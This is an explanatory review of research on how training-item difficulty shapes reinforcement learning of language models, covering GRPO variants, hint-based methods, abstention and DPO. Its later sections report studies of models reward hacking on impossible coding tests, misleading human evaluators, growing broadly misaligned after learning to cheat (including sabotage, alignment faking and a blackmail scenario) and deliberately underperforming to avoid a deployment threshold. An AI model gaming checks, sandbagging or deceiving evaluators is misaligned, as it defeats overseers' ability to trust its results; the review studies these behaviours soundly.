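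Zhang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct rollout and test performance. This is weaker evidence than it looks that these all-failed groups do harm. The checkpoints came from two versions of GRPO, one stronger than the other, and the researchers expressed each score relative to the better of the two at that step. A stronger model fails fewer training problems and scores higher on tests, so the correlation would appear even if all-failed groups did no harm. To show that they do, researchers would have to change the share of these groups while keeping the rest of the training the same.

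### Losing rare correct solutions

Training on uncertain items can also make a model stop finding solutions it used to find. If a problem has a common solution and a rare one, a group of sampled answers may include the common solution and some wrong answers but not the rare solution. The update then makes the common solution more likely, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare one tends to become less likely even though it is correct.

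Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and uses the rare solution with probability t, the chance that a group of N is mixed but misses the rare solution is

(1 − t)^N − (p − t)^N − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 50% and t is 5%. The chance is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, while large ones usually include the rare solution. The common group size of 8 is in the risky range between them.

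Training runs on Qwen2.5 7B followed a similar pattern. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of 8, ordinary GRPO more than tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt. But the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell by 6.4 points, so it now effectively failed some problems it used to solve occasionally. On tests outside mathematics, the fall was larger, from 70.7% to 55.9%.

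F-GRPO reduces the loss by giving less weight to groups with many correct rollouts. It multiplies each advantage by

(1 − share of correct rollouts in the group)^γ

where γ sets the strength of the effect and was usually 0.5. A group with seven correct rollouts out of eight then keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one keeps 94%. Combined with GRPO's own weighting, this moves the peak from a pass rate of one half to one third. With groups of 8, the method came close to ordinary GRPO with groups of 32 on both measures, at a quarter of the rollouts. Outside mathematics, pass@256 recovered only to 63.3%, still well below the base model.

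The loss can also occur when a problem has only one solution. In a maze task with one accepted path per maze, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@k during training, and F-GRPO reduced the drop. The model must have stopped solving some mazes altogether, presumably because training concentrated on mazes it already solved more often.

### What happens to hallucination, calibration and honesty?

These results concern accuracy and efficiency, so they don't show whether a pass-rate filter makes a model more truthful or better at judging its own answers.

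The closest evidence on hallucination comes from *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026). They point out that a correctness reward checks only the final answer. A model might write in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract the claim, and still correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. The rollout gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces every token in it, including the false claim.

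To measure the effect, they trained six open models with GRPO on questions about stories or general knowledge, and collected false claims from rollouts whose final answers were right. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question with the claim as one option. After training had rewarded a claim, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Retracting a claim barely changed how strongly the models memorized it.

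Memorization was generally strongest on the questions with the fewest correct rollouts. GRPO's weighting may help explain this, because it reinforces a false claim much more strongly when the claim appears in the only correct rollout. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only +0.38. Harder questions may also involve facts the model knows less securely. The researchers left out questions whose rollouts were all correct or all incorrect, so all the questions here were uncertain items. The models also became less likely to abstain on the claims that training had rewarded, by 7.23% on average.

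Choosing a false claim from a list is different from stating it unprompted, but the models also assigned the claims a higher probability when given only the original question. Atmakuru and Goyal compared questions within the same training run and did not train separate models on easy and hard questions, so the result doesn't establish that a filter favouring easier questions would reduce hallucination overall.

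Hard questions can reinforce false claims in the model's reasoning when it reaches the right answer by luck, but they can also teach it to abstain. Filtering them out could therefore increase hallucination when the reward covers abstention. KARL, from Gao and colleagues, rewards abstention only when no rollout in the group is right, so removing the hardest questions removes most of the model's chances to learn to abstain.

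What a model is rewarded for can greatly affect how much it hallucinates, even when difficulty stays the same. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on criteria specific to each request, it became more helpful, but its rate of invented product identifiers was 29.5%, compared with 11.3% for a model trained only on automatically checkable rewards. Adding five general criteria aimed at such problems cut the rate to 7.7%.

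Most of the available results on calibration, including the two below, describe reinforcement learning as a whole and don't separate the effects of easy and hard training items. Ma and colleagues found that as Qwen3 8B's average confidence rose during GRPO training, the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost as confident in its least sure answers as in its surest. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models with stronger RLVR training attempted far more factual questions instead of declining them.

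A developer training calibration or abstention should also be careful about filtering by correctness. The peak at a pass rate of one half follows from a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness. Rewards for accurate confidence or for abstention can provide a signal even when no response in a group is correct, and a correctness filter would discard that group. Filtering on whether total reward differs within the group would keep it.

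## Can a model learn from problems it never solves?

A model trained using GRPO with a correctness reward learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, which happens often on hard datasets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 4B Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used mathematics training set. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half. Standard filters such as dynamic sampling discard the rest.

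Ordinary training only slowly reduces the share of problems a model never solves. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a Qwen2.5 7B model had no correct rollout on 79.2% of the DAPO problems before training and 77.5% after one epoch of GRPO.

To study such problems, Qu and colleagues collected 256 that Qwen3 4B Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They allowed about 32,000 tokens per attempt so that length limits would not cause the failures. The problems were not strictly impossible, since 0.57% of the untrained model's answers, or about one in 175, were right when the researchers tested it on them again.

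### Does more exploration help?

Qu and colleagues tried two ways of getting a model to explore more varied answers, but neither made noticeably more problems solvable than ordinary training did. They first added a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In a separate run, they loosened clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, so that a rare success would have more effect. Both changes raised entropy until much of the exploration was random. With looser clipping, a single update toward a rare correct solution takes probability away from the tokens the model usually prefers, but it isn't enough to teach the whole solution.

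Training the model to maximise pass@k did worse than training it on the ordinary reward, pass@1, and a larger k made it worse still. Pass@k is zero whenever pass@1 is zero, so the new objective can't produce a first success. When a success occurs, it also makes the credit for right and wrong rollouts more similar, which slows learning.

### Easy problems can get in the way

Adding easier problems in the hope that skills learned on them will carry over can leave a model solving fewer hard problems than if it had trained on the hard ones alone. Qu and colleagues mixed the 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first but soon levelled off. Its final pass@16 on them was 23.8%, compared with 32.9% after training on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones that the model solved about 60% of the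 time, it ended up solving even fewer of the hard ones.

An experiment with only two problems, one easy and one hard, isolates the effect. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it earned no reward until one attempt succeeded by chance, and then it improved quickly. When the researchers added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning.

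The imbalance comes partly from the size of the updates. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a problem with a pass rate of 30% gets updates about 42 times as large, on average, as one with a pass rate of 0.5%. The model uses the same weights for both problems, so the large updates from the easier one can make a first success on the harder one less likely. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

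### Starting from part of a solution

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, makes a first success more likely by showing the model the beginning of a reference solution, such as one written by a person. It works as follows:

1. For each hard problem, the developer tries beginnings of several lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, the developer uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
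2. The developer puts this prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to continue from it.
3. The model writes its own continuation and earns a reward if the final answer is right. It never trains to imitate the reference text.
4. Training uses equal numbers of hard problems with and without their prefixes.

The researchers test the model without prefixes, so what it learns with them has to transfer. Training with a prefix teaches the model to finish a solution from a promising midpoint, so without one it only has to reach a similar point by itself. Transfer should be stronger if the model revisits the early steps while it works from a prefix, since those steps are closer to what it might write unaided. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to repeat the partial solution. It then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them.

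The table shows the results in percent, all without prefixes at test time. HMMT is another mathematics contest, harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard set: pass@1 | Hard set: pass@16 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: pass@16 | HMMT 2025: pass@1 | HMMT 2025: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
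| 256 hard, with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 82.6 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 82.5 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 83.9 | 38.1 | 67.2 |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 83.8 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

POPE removed most of the interference on the hard set. But the model had trained on those problems, so the AIME and HMMT contests are a better test of generalization. The paper highlights the gain on AIME from the mixture with 256 easy problems, where pass@1 rose from 48% to over 58% and pass@16 from 77% to over 83%. Nearly all of this came from ordinary training on the mixture, which reached 57.2% and 82.5% without prefixes. The prefixes mattered more on HMMT, where they raised pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4% in the largest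 mixture. Adding easy problems hurt performance on the hard set but helped on AIME, so interference is not a good reason to leave them out.

Imitating the reference solutions worked much worse than using them as prefixes. After SFT on the full solutions, only 2.0% of the model's answers on the hard set were right, and its pass@1 on AIME fell to 33.9%, well below its starting score. SFT on a prefix followed by the model's own successful continuation did less damage, but still only 5.1% of answers on the hard set were right, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

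### Correcting for the hint

POPE trains the model on answers it writes with a hint, but users won't supply one. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for this difference by giving each token of a hinted rollout a weight:

weight = probability of the token without the hint / probability of the token with the hint

The correction keeps full credit for steps the model would have written anyway and gives little to steps copied from the hint. For whole rollouts, the average weight is p/q for right answers and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones, where p is the pass rate without the hint and q is the pass rate with it. If a hint raises the pass rate from 1% to 50%, right answers keep only 2% of their credit on average, and the penalty for wrong ones nearly doubles. In theory, the correction removes most of the positive signal the hint created. In practice, the weights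 apply token by token, so the model can still get credit for steps that don't depend on the hint.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues tested the method on 595 problems from the MATH dataset that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. After training, pass@1 on three other mathematics benchmarks averaged 31.7%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary GRPO and 30.3% for their version of POPE. About two-thirds of the gain over GRPO came from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, and pass@16 was no higher than with POPE. The model still could not solve most of the training problems, with a pass@16 of 14.8%.

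The correction seems more useful for smaller models, although the researchers ran each experiment only once. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, two other hint-based methods scored slightly below ordinary GRPO, POPE scored slightly above it, and the corrected method scored highest. On the training problems, however, the corrected 3-billion-parameter model was right in only 1.3% of its attempts, compared with 6.1% for POPE. This is consistent with the corrected method giving less credit for hinted successes, and it suggests that some of what the model learned with POPE on those problems did not carry over to others.

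### Adjusting the amount of help

As a model improves, a fixed-length prefix makes a problem too easy. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) introduces AdaPrefix-GRPO, which adjusts prefix lengths every ten steps to keep the average success rate near 50%. The method gives harder problems longer prefixes and gradually removes all prefixes over the last fifth of training.

Beliaev tested AdaPrefix-GRPO on Qwen3 1.7B with a set of hard mathematics problems. On new problems from the same set, the model reached a pass@1 of 48.2%, compared with 36.2% for fixed prefixes and 30.1% for ordinary GRPO. Each method used the same amount of computation, not counting the initial measurements that AdaPrefix-GRPO needs.

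The trained model's pass@1 was also about 17% on problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts is a fairly loose test, so the model may have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally before training. Beliaev notes that the method needs reference solutions and can't help when the model can't follow them.

Reference solutions can also be wrong. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, RGPO, that limits the damage. RGPO reveals one more piece of the solution after each epoch in which the model fails a problem and hides one after each epoch in which it succeeds. If every unaided attempt has failed but a hinted answer is correct, the model learns to produce that answer from the problem alone.

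The researchers first tried this in a simulation where each hard problem required four difficult decisions. There were eight types of difficult decision, and the reference solutions always got three of those types wrong. The next table gives accuracy on new hard problems without hints.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning plus imitation of the reference | 12.8% |
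| Full reference always visible in training | 1% (chance) |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

If the four decisions were independent random draws, about 15% of the hard problems ((5/8)⁴) would avoid all three flawed types. The model that imitated the reference scored close to this, so it seems to have learned the flaws too. RGPO did about as badly when the researchers stopped checking whether hinted answers were correct. With the check, an average of 7.4 accepted answers per run was enough, because the same decisions recurred across problems.

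Qwen2.5 3B averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks after training with RGPO, compared with 19.7% after training with GRPO.

A developer without reference solutions could instead score the individual steps of failed attempts. *VeriGate* does this only when every rollout in a group is wrong, using a process reward model, which is trained to judge steps. In the paper's comparison, such judgments matched correctness least well on DAPO-MATH, the dataset where all-failed groups are common.

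### Why isolated facts are different

These methods work because a model can sometimes build a new skill out of parts it already has. Suppose a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 1% of the time. If training on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it will solve the whole problem about 33% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can chain them together.

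An isolated fact has no such parts. A model can't work out when an obscure singer was born from what it knows about birth years in general. It might guess the right year, and a reward would then make that answer more likely, but this wouldn't help with any other singer. Revealing the decade would supply part of the fact without teaching the model how to find the rest. SFT can teach the fact directly, but training on unknown facts risks hallucination.

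When a model doesn't know a fact, training it to abstain therefore often makes more sense than giving it hints. The two methods can also conflict, because once a hint produced a success, KARL's reward would penalise the model for declining to answer.

Some cases fall in between. A model can infer some facts from others, and reasoning helps it recall some stored facts that it can't produce directly. But a mathematics problem may depend on a theorem the model has never learned. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a partial solution may not be enough for such problems, and that developers may need to train the model on the missing material.

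### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do, an effect called sharpening. The main evidence for sharpening is a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. With up to 1,024 attempts, problems that only the trained models solved made up at most 1% of two mathematics benchmarks.

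This is compatible with POPE's results. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. By that measure, many of POPE's hard problems would count as solvable before training. But for someone who asks the model only once, an increase in the success rate from 0.6% to 15.5% is close to a new ability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256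 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the trained model failed every attempt at a larger number that the base model had solved at least once.

They then updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from eight failed rollouts, but they scored a wrong answer as −1, which presumably let training push the model away from its failed attempts.

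In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found that training on hard problems did the most to expand what a model can solve. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on different parts of the MATH dataset and measured pass@128 on OlympiadBench. The score was 68.8% before training, 69.9% after training on hard problems, 67.9% after training on the full dataset and 66.4% after training on easy problems. These differences are small, and on another benchmark all three trained models scored below the original.

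Longer training on hard problems had a clearer effect. The model solved more and more of the problems the original model had never solved, but it forgot how to solve easier ones, so its overall pass@128 fell. This may explain some of the disagreement, because forgetting can outweigh the new solutions on familiar mathematics, while the base model has little to forget on tasks it does badly.

Yang's own results support sharpening. Yang compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. A problem counted as unsolved if a model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Because eight attempts can miss a solvable problem by chance, Yang took the trained model's score on problems the starting model had left unsolved and subtracted the starting model's score on problems the trained model had left unsolved. The difference was at most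 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model sometimes solved.

Two of these models, QuestA and KnowRL, had received extra help with hard problems during training, yet newly solved problems added at most 1.8 points to their scores. Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, supplying the physical set-up of each problem in five ways. None of the five clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. These results are a reason to doubt that hints reliably expand what a model can do. However, all 20 released models were trained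 from models that could already reason at length, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

In a much larger experiment, *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters and found both effects at different times. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. A study of only the later part of such a run would find sharpening and miss the new abilities the model had gained earlier.

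## What does a model learn from tasks that have no honest solution?

Hints and extra practice help only when a problem has a solution and the checker recognises it. Some training tasks fail one of these conditions. A mathematics question may omit a number needed to solve it, a program's tests may require the wrong output, or an answer may take so long to check that a hurried evaluator approves whatever sounds right. On such tasks, an honest response may earn nothing while a bluff or a trick earns the full reward. A low pass rate doesn't distinguish these tasks from ones that are just hard.

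### Questions with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but training rewarded only correct answers, never refusals. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it refused 8%, and the other three models refused at most 1%. The training data contained no unanswerable questions, so the drop in refusals came from training on ordinary ones.

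To restore it, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini alter some problems so that they had no answer. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 now referred only to "some positive integers". On altered problems, only a refusal scored 1. The table compares ordinary training with training in which these problems made up 10% of the data. The last column averages the study's five mathematics benchmarks.

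| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Making 1% of the training problems altered ones had almost no effect, and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B needed 30% before it refused reliably. At 50%, accuracy fell much further, to about 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and 25% for Llama, roughly 10 points lower than after training without altered problems.

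The spread of refusals from mathematics to factual questions is not enough to support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. In mathematics the models clearly did discriminate, because they still solved nearly as many ordinary problems. However, only 87% of the problems altered by o3-mini met the researchers' standard in a manual check, so training probably rewarded some refusals of questions that did have an answer.

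Training only on solvable problems can make a model better or worse at recognising unsolvable ones. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built matching sets of solvable and unsolvable puzzles and competition problems. For instance, they made a maze unsolvable by blocking a junction that every route passed through. After training on solvable problems only, Llama 3 8B recognised 4.1% of the unsolvable ones, down from 34.6%. But Qwen3 4B recognised 62.6%, up from 38.8%, perhaps because it had become better at searching a puzzle thoroughly enough to rule out a solution.

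The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 whenever the model called a solvable problem unsolvable, with no penalty for a wrong answer. If the training data contain no unsolvable problems, using that label can only lower the reward. Qwen3 1.7B stopped using it, and its detection rate for unsolvable problems was 4.2%, compared with 68.8% after the same training without the penalty. When the data did include unsolvable problems, the penalty did little harm. With it, Qwen3 4B detected 81.5% of them, compared with 84.8% without it, and solved 62.6% of the solvable problems, compared with 60.6%.

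Longer training with both the penalty and the unsolvable problems brought Qwen3 4B to 87.5% detection and 69.4% accuracy. Most of the gain in detection came from puzzles. On competition mathematics with a planted contradiction, detection rose only from 14.8% to 40.4%.

Peng and colleagues gave the model a separate phrase for problems beyond its own ability, and rewarded it for using the phrase only when the accuracy of its rollouts was below a target. A model can be right about whether a problem has an answer but wrong about whether it can solve the problem, or the reverse. If it says "I don't know" for both kinds of problem, users can't tell whether the problem has no answer or the model just can't solve it, which they would want to know.

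### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models often notice that a question is incomplete and still answer it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. They then carried on, sometimes estimating the missing number. Across six model families, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the instruction-tuned versions were, on average, better at abstaining.

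*Solving versus Verifying* (2026) found something similar with tax cases. A model asked to calculate the tax abstained when facts were missing, but when the facts contradicted one another, it gave the answer to the original, consistent case 63–76% of the time. After a second request to look for contradictions, the same model abstained on 70–83% of those cases. So the model could find many of the contradictions, and the request to solve the case seems to have kept it from reporting them.

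A reward can correct this with fairly little loss of accuracy. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions, using three rewards. All three increased abstention on unanswerable questions, by 17.5 points on average. The simplest gave credit for a right answer or a justified abstention, and it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points. Adding a penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points. Penalising only the reasoning that followed the first mention of missing information lowered it by 3 points and made the reasoning 44% shorter. The simplest reward is therefore enough to teach abstention, and the third mainly saves computation.

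### Tests that no honest program can pass

In coding, the reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. If the tests contradict the instructions, a program can pass only by exploiting the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to narrow rewards, because a checker that scores only the outcome can reward fabricated work as highly as sound work.

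*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat on coding tasks that have no honest solution. The researchers altered the tests in two established benchmarks to conflict with the written instructions and told the models that the instructions took priority, so any pass counted as cheating. On realistic tasks with several files and contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that looked wrong. With that stricter prompt, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, still cheated 33% of the time.

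These figures describe finished models. To find out what a model learns from such tasks, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used GRPO to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt listed the available loopholes. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training.

Cheating on code also worsened behaviour unrelated to code. Jose and Stastny scored each model on ten measures of misaligned behaviour, including deceiving users, helping people misuse it and framing a colleague for a violation. The average score rose as the models learned to cheat. They were replicating a November 2025 study by Anthropic, in which models that had learned to exploit coding tasks then sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned during training.

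However, the effect in the replication was small. One of the ten measures is a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, a kind of test that critics consider unrealistic. Without that measure, the average score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Is the difficulty or the reward to blame?

Jose and Stastny's controls suggest that the misalignment came from rewarding cheating, not from the tasks themselves. Models that trained on the same tasks but never learned to cheat did not become more misaligned. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed also scored lower on misalignment than the cheaters. Neither control is decisive, because a model that can't pass the tests and doesn't cheat earns almost no reward, so it learns little from GRPO. These runs show that failing impossible tasks is harmless, but they don't show what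 happens when a model learns a lot from hard tasks that it can solve honestly.

The most informative control changed only the prompt, which told the model that cheating was acceptable or even useful in this exercise. This method is called inoculation prompting. The tasks were just as impossible and the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated, so the difficulty of the tasks can't be the cause of misalignment. Even cheating seems to cause misalignment mainly when the model has reason to treat it as wrong. Anthropic's study found the same benefit from inoculation prompting, but a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found none in the models it tested.

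The researchers also tried to supply this context in advance by training the model on some 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a service to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but what it said was evidently a poor guide to what it would learn from cheating. Its misalignment score, again without the blackmail scenario, rose from 0.298 to 0.432 after it learned to cheat, compared with 0.334 after training with the loopholes closed.

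A cleaner experiment on the effect of difficulty would train two models on tasks with the same low starting pass rate, using correct tests for one model and incorrect tests for the other, and then compare their behaviour outside those tasks.

### Answers that evaluators cannot check

When people judge the answers, the reward can be wrong even if every question has an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), preference training that uses a reward model. Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right.

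After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers, though accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward model was trained on general chat preferences, and from 41.0% to 65.1% when it was trained on judgments of this kind of task. For a separate model that wrote programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less, which again suggests that the reward was a cause.

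Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens, when the full passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough text to settle the question. The reward models were not given the story. The model in training therefore could not work out the answer to most of these questions, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded good. In their reproduction, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

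Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. When they shortened the stories again, Llama 3.1 learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement, but perhaps not everything in the original result.

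They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not redo the human study, so nobody has shown that evaluators would do better with the corrected models. They also accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and note that it already has in systems trained on user feedback. Still, the 2024 figures mostly reflect cases where the model lacked the information to answer and the judge lacked the information to notice, so they are weak evidence about questions that are merely hard to check.

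### Remove the task, repair the checker or reward an honest report?

Removing unanswerable questions is a mistake, because the model practices refusing on them. Removing tasks with broken tests makes more sense, but the usual pass-rate filters won't reliably find them. Dynamic sampling skips such a task while every attempt fails, but keeps it once an attempt cheats successfully, and GRPO then reinforces the cheat. A better check is to run a known correct solution and see whether it fails the tests. Zhong and colleagues did this for their realistic multi-file tasks, but not for the short problems, which had no standard solutions.

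Developers can sometimes address the cause by repairing the checker, as restoring the full stories did for the reading questions. In coding, hiding the tests from the model cut cheating almost to zero but also lowered its performance on legitimate tasks. Letting it read but not change the tests restored that performance but prevented only some of the cheating.

Developers will miss some faulty tasks, so it helps to give the model an honest option when it meets one. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In training, however, the tests would not reward a flag, so the developer would have to do so separately. The model could then start flagging hard but fair tasks, much as rewarding abstention can make a model abstain needlessly. A penalty for false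 alarms, like the one Peng and colleagues used, might limit this.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement that OpenAI has tested. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the task required and whether the answer complied. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. Suppose an honest attempt at a task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance. Cheating then earns the answer a higher expected reward. But if the judge would accept a false denial half the time and a true admission more often than that, admitting the cheating earns the confession a higher expected reward than denying it.

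The researchers tested this with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers. Confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate in those cases, eventually reaching nearly 100%. Confirming a fault that the model has pointed out is much easier than finding one.

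Confession training also made models more likely to admit bad behaviour on tests unlike the training tasks, with one apparent exception. When a model had deliberately done badly to avoid a threshold that would block its deployment, it often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the omission is serious because the reason distinguishes deception from error.

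Confessions were also less reliable when the model had failed because it was confused. A model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise, which limits what the method can do about confident errors. Confessing also doesn't prevent cheating, because the model still gets the reward for cheating. If that reward makes models misbehave in other situations, confession training might make the misbehaviour easier to detect without reducing it. Researchers could test this by measuring misalignment in models trained to cheat, with and without confessions.

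## Should preference training use clear comparisons or hard ones?

When no automatic check can score a response, developers often train on comparisons between responses instead. Like a question, a comparison can be known, uncertain or failed, depending on whether the model already favours the response the judge preferred, leans neither way, or favours the other one. Studies of which comparisons to use seem to contradict each other. One study's best results came from discarding the hardest half of the data, and another's came from training on the hardest tenth.

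### What DPO does with a pair

DPO, the main method in these studies, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and gives each response an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability under the model / probability under the reference)

The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts. The implicit reward gap is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is

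loss = −ln σ(gap), where σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The loss is 0.13 for a gap of 2, 0.69 for a gap of zero and 2.13 for a gap of −2. The size of the update is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 for the same gaps. Unlike GRPO with a correctness reward, DPO therefore learns most from the items the model gets wrong, which are the pairs it ranks opposite to their labels, including any that are mislabeled.

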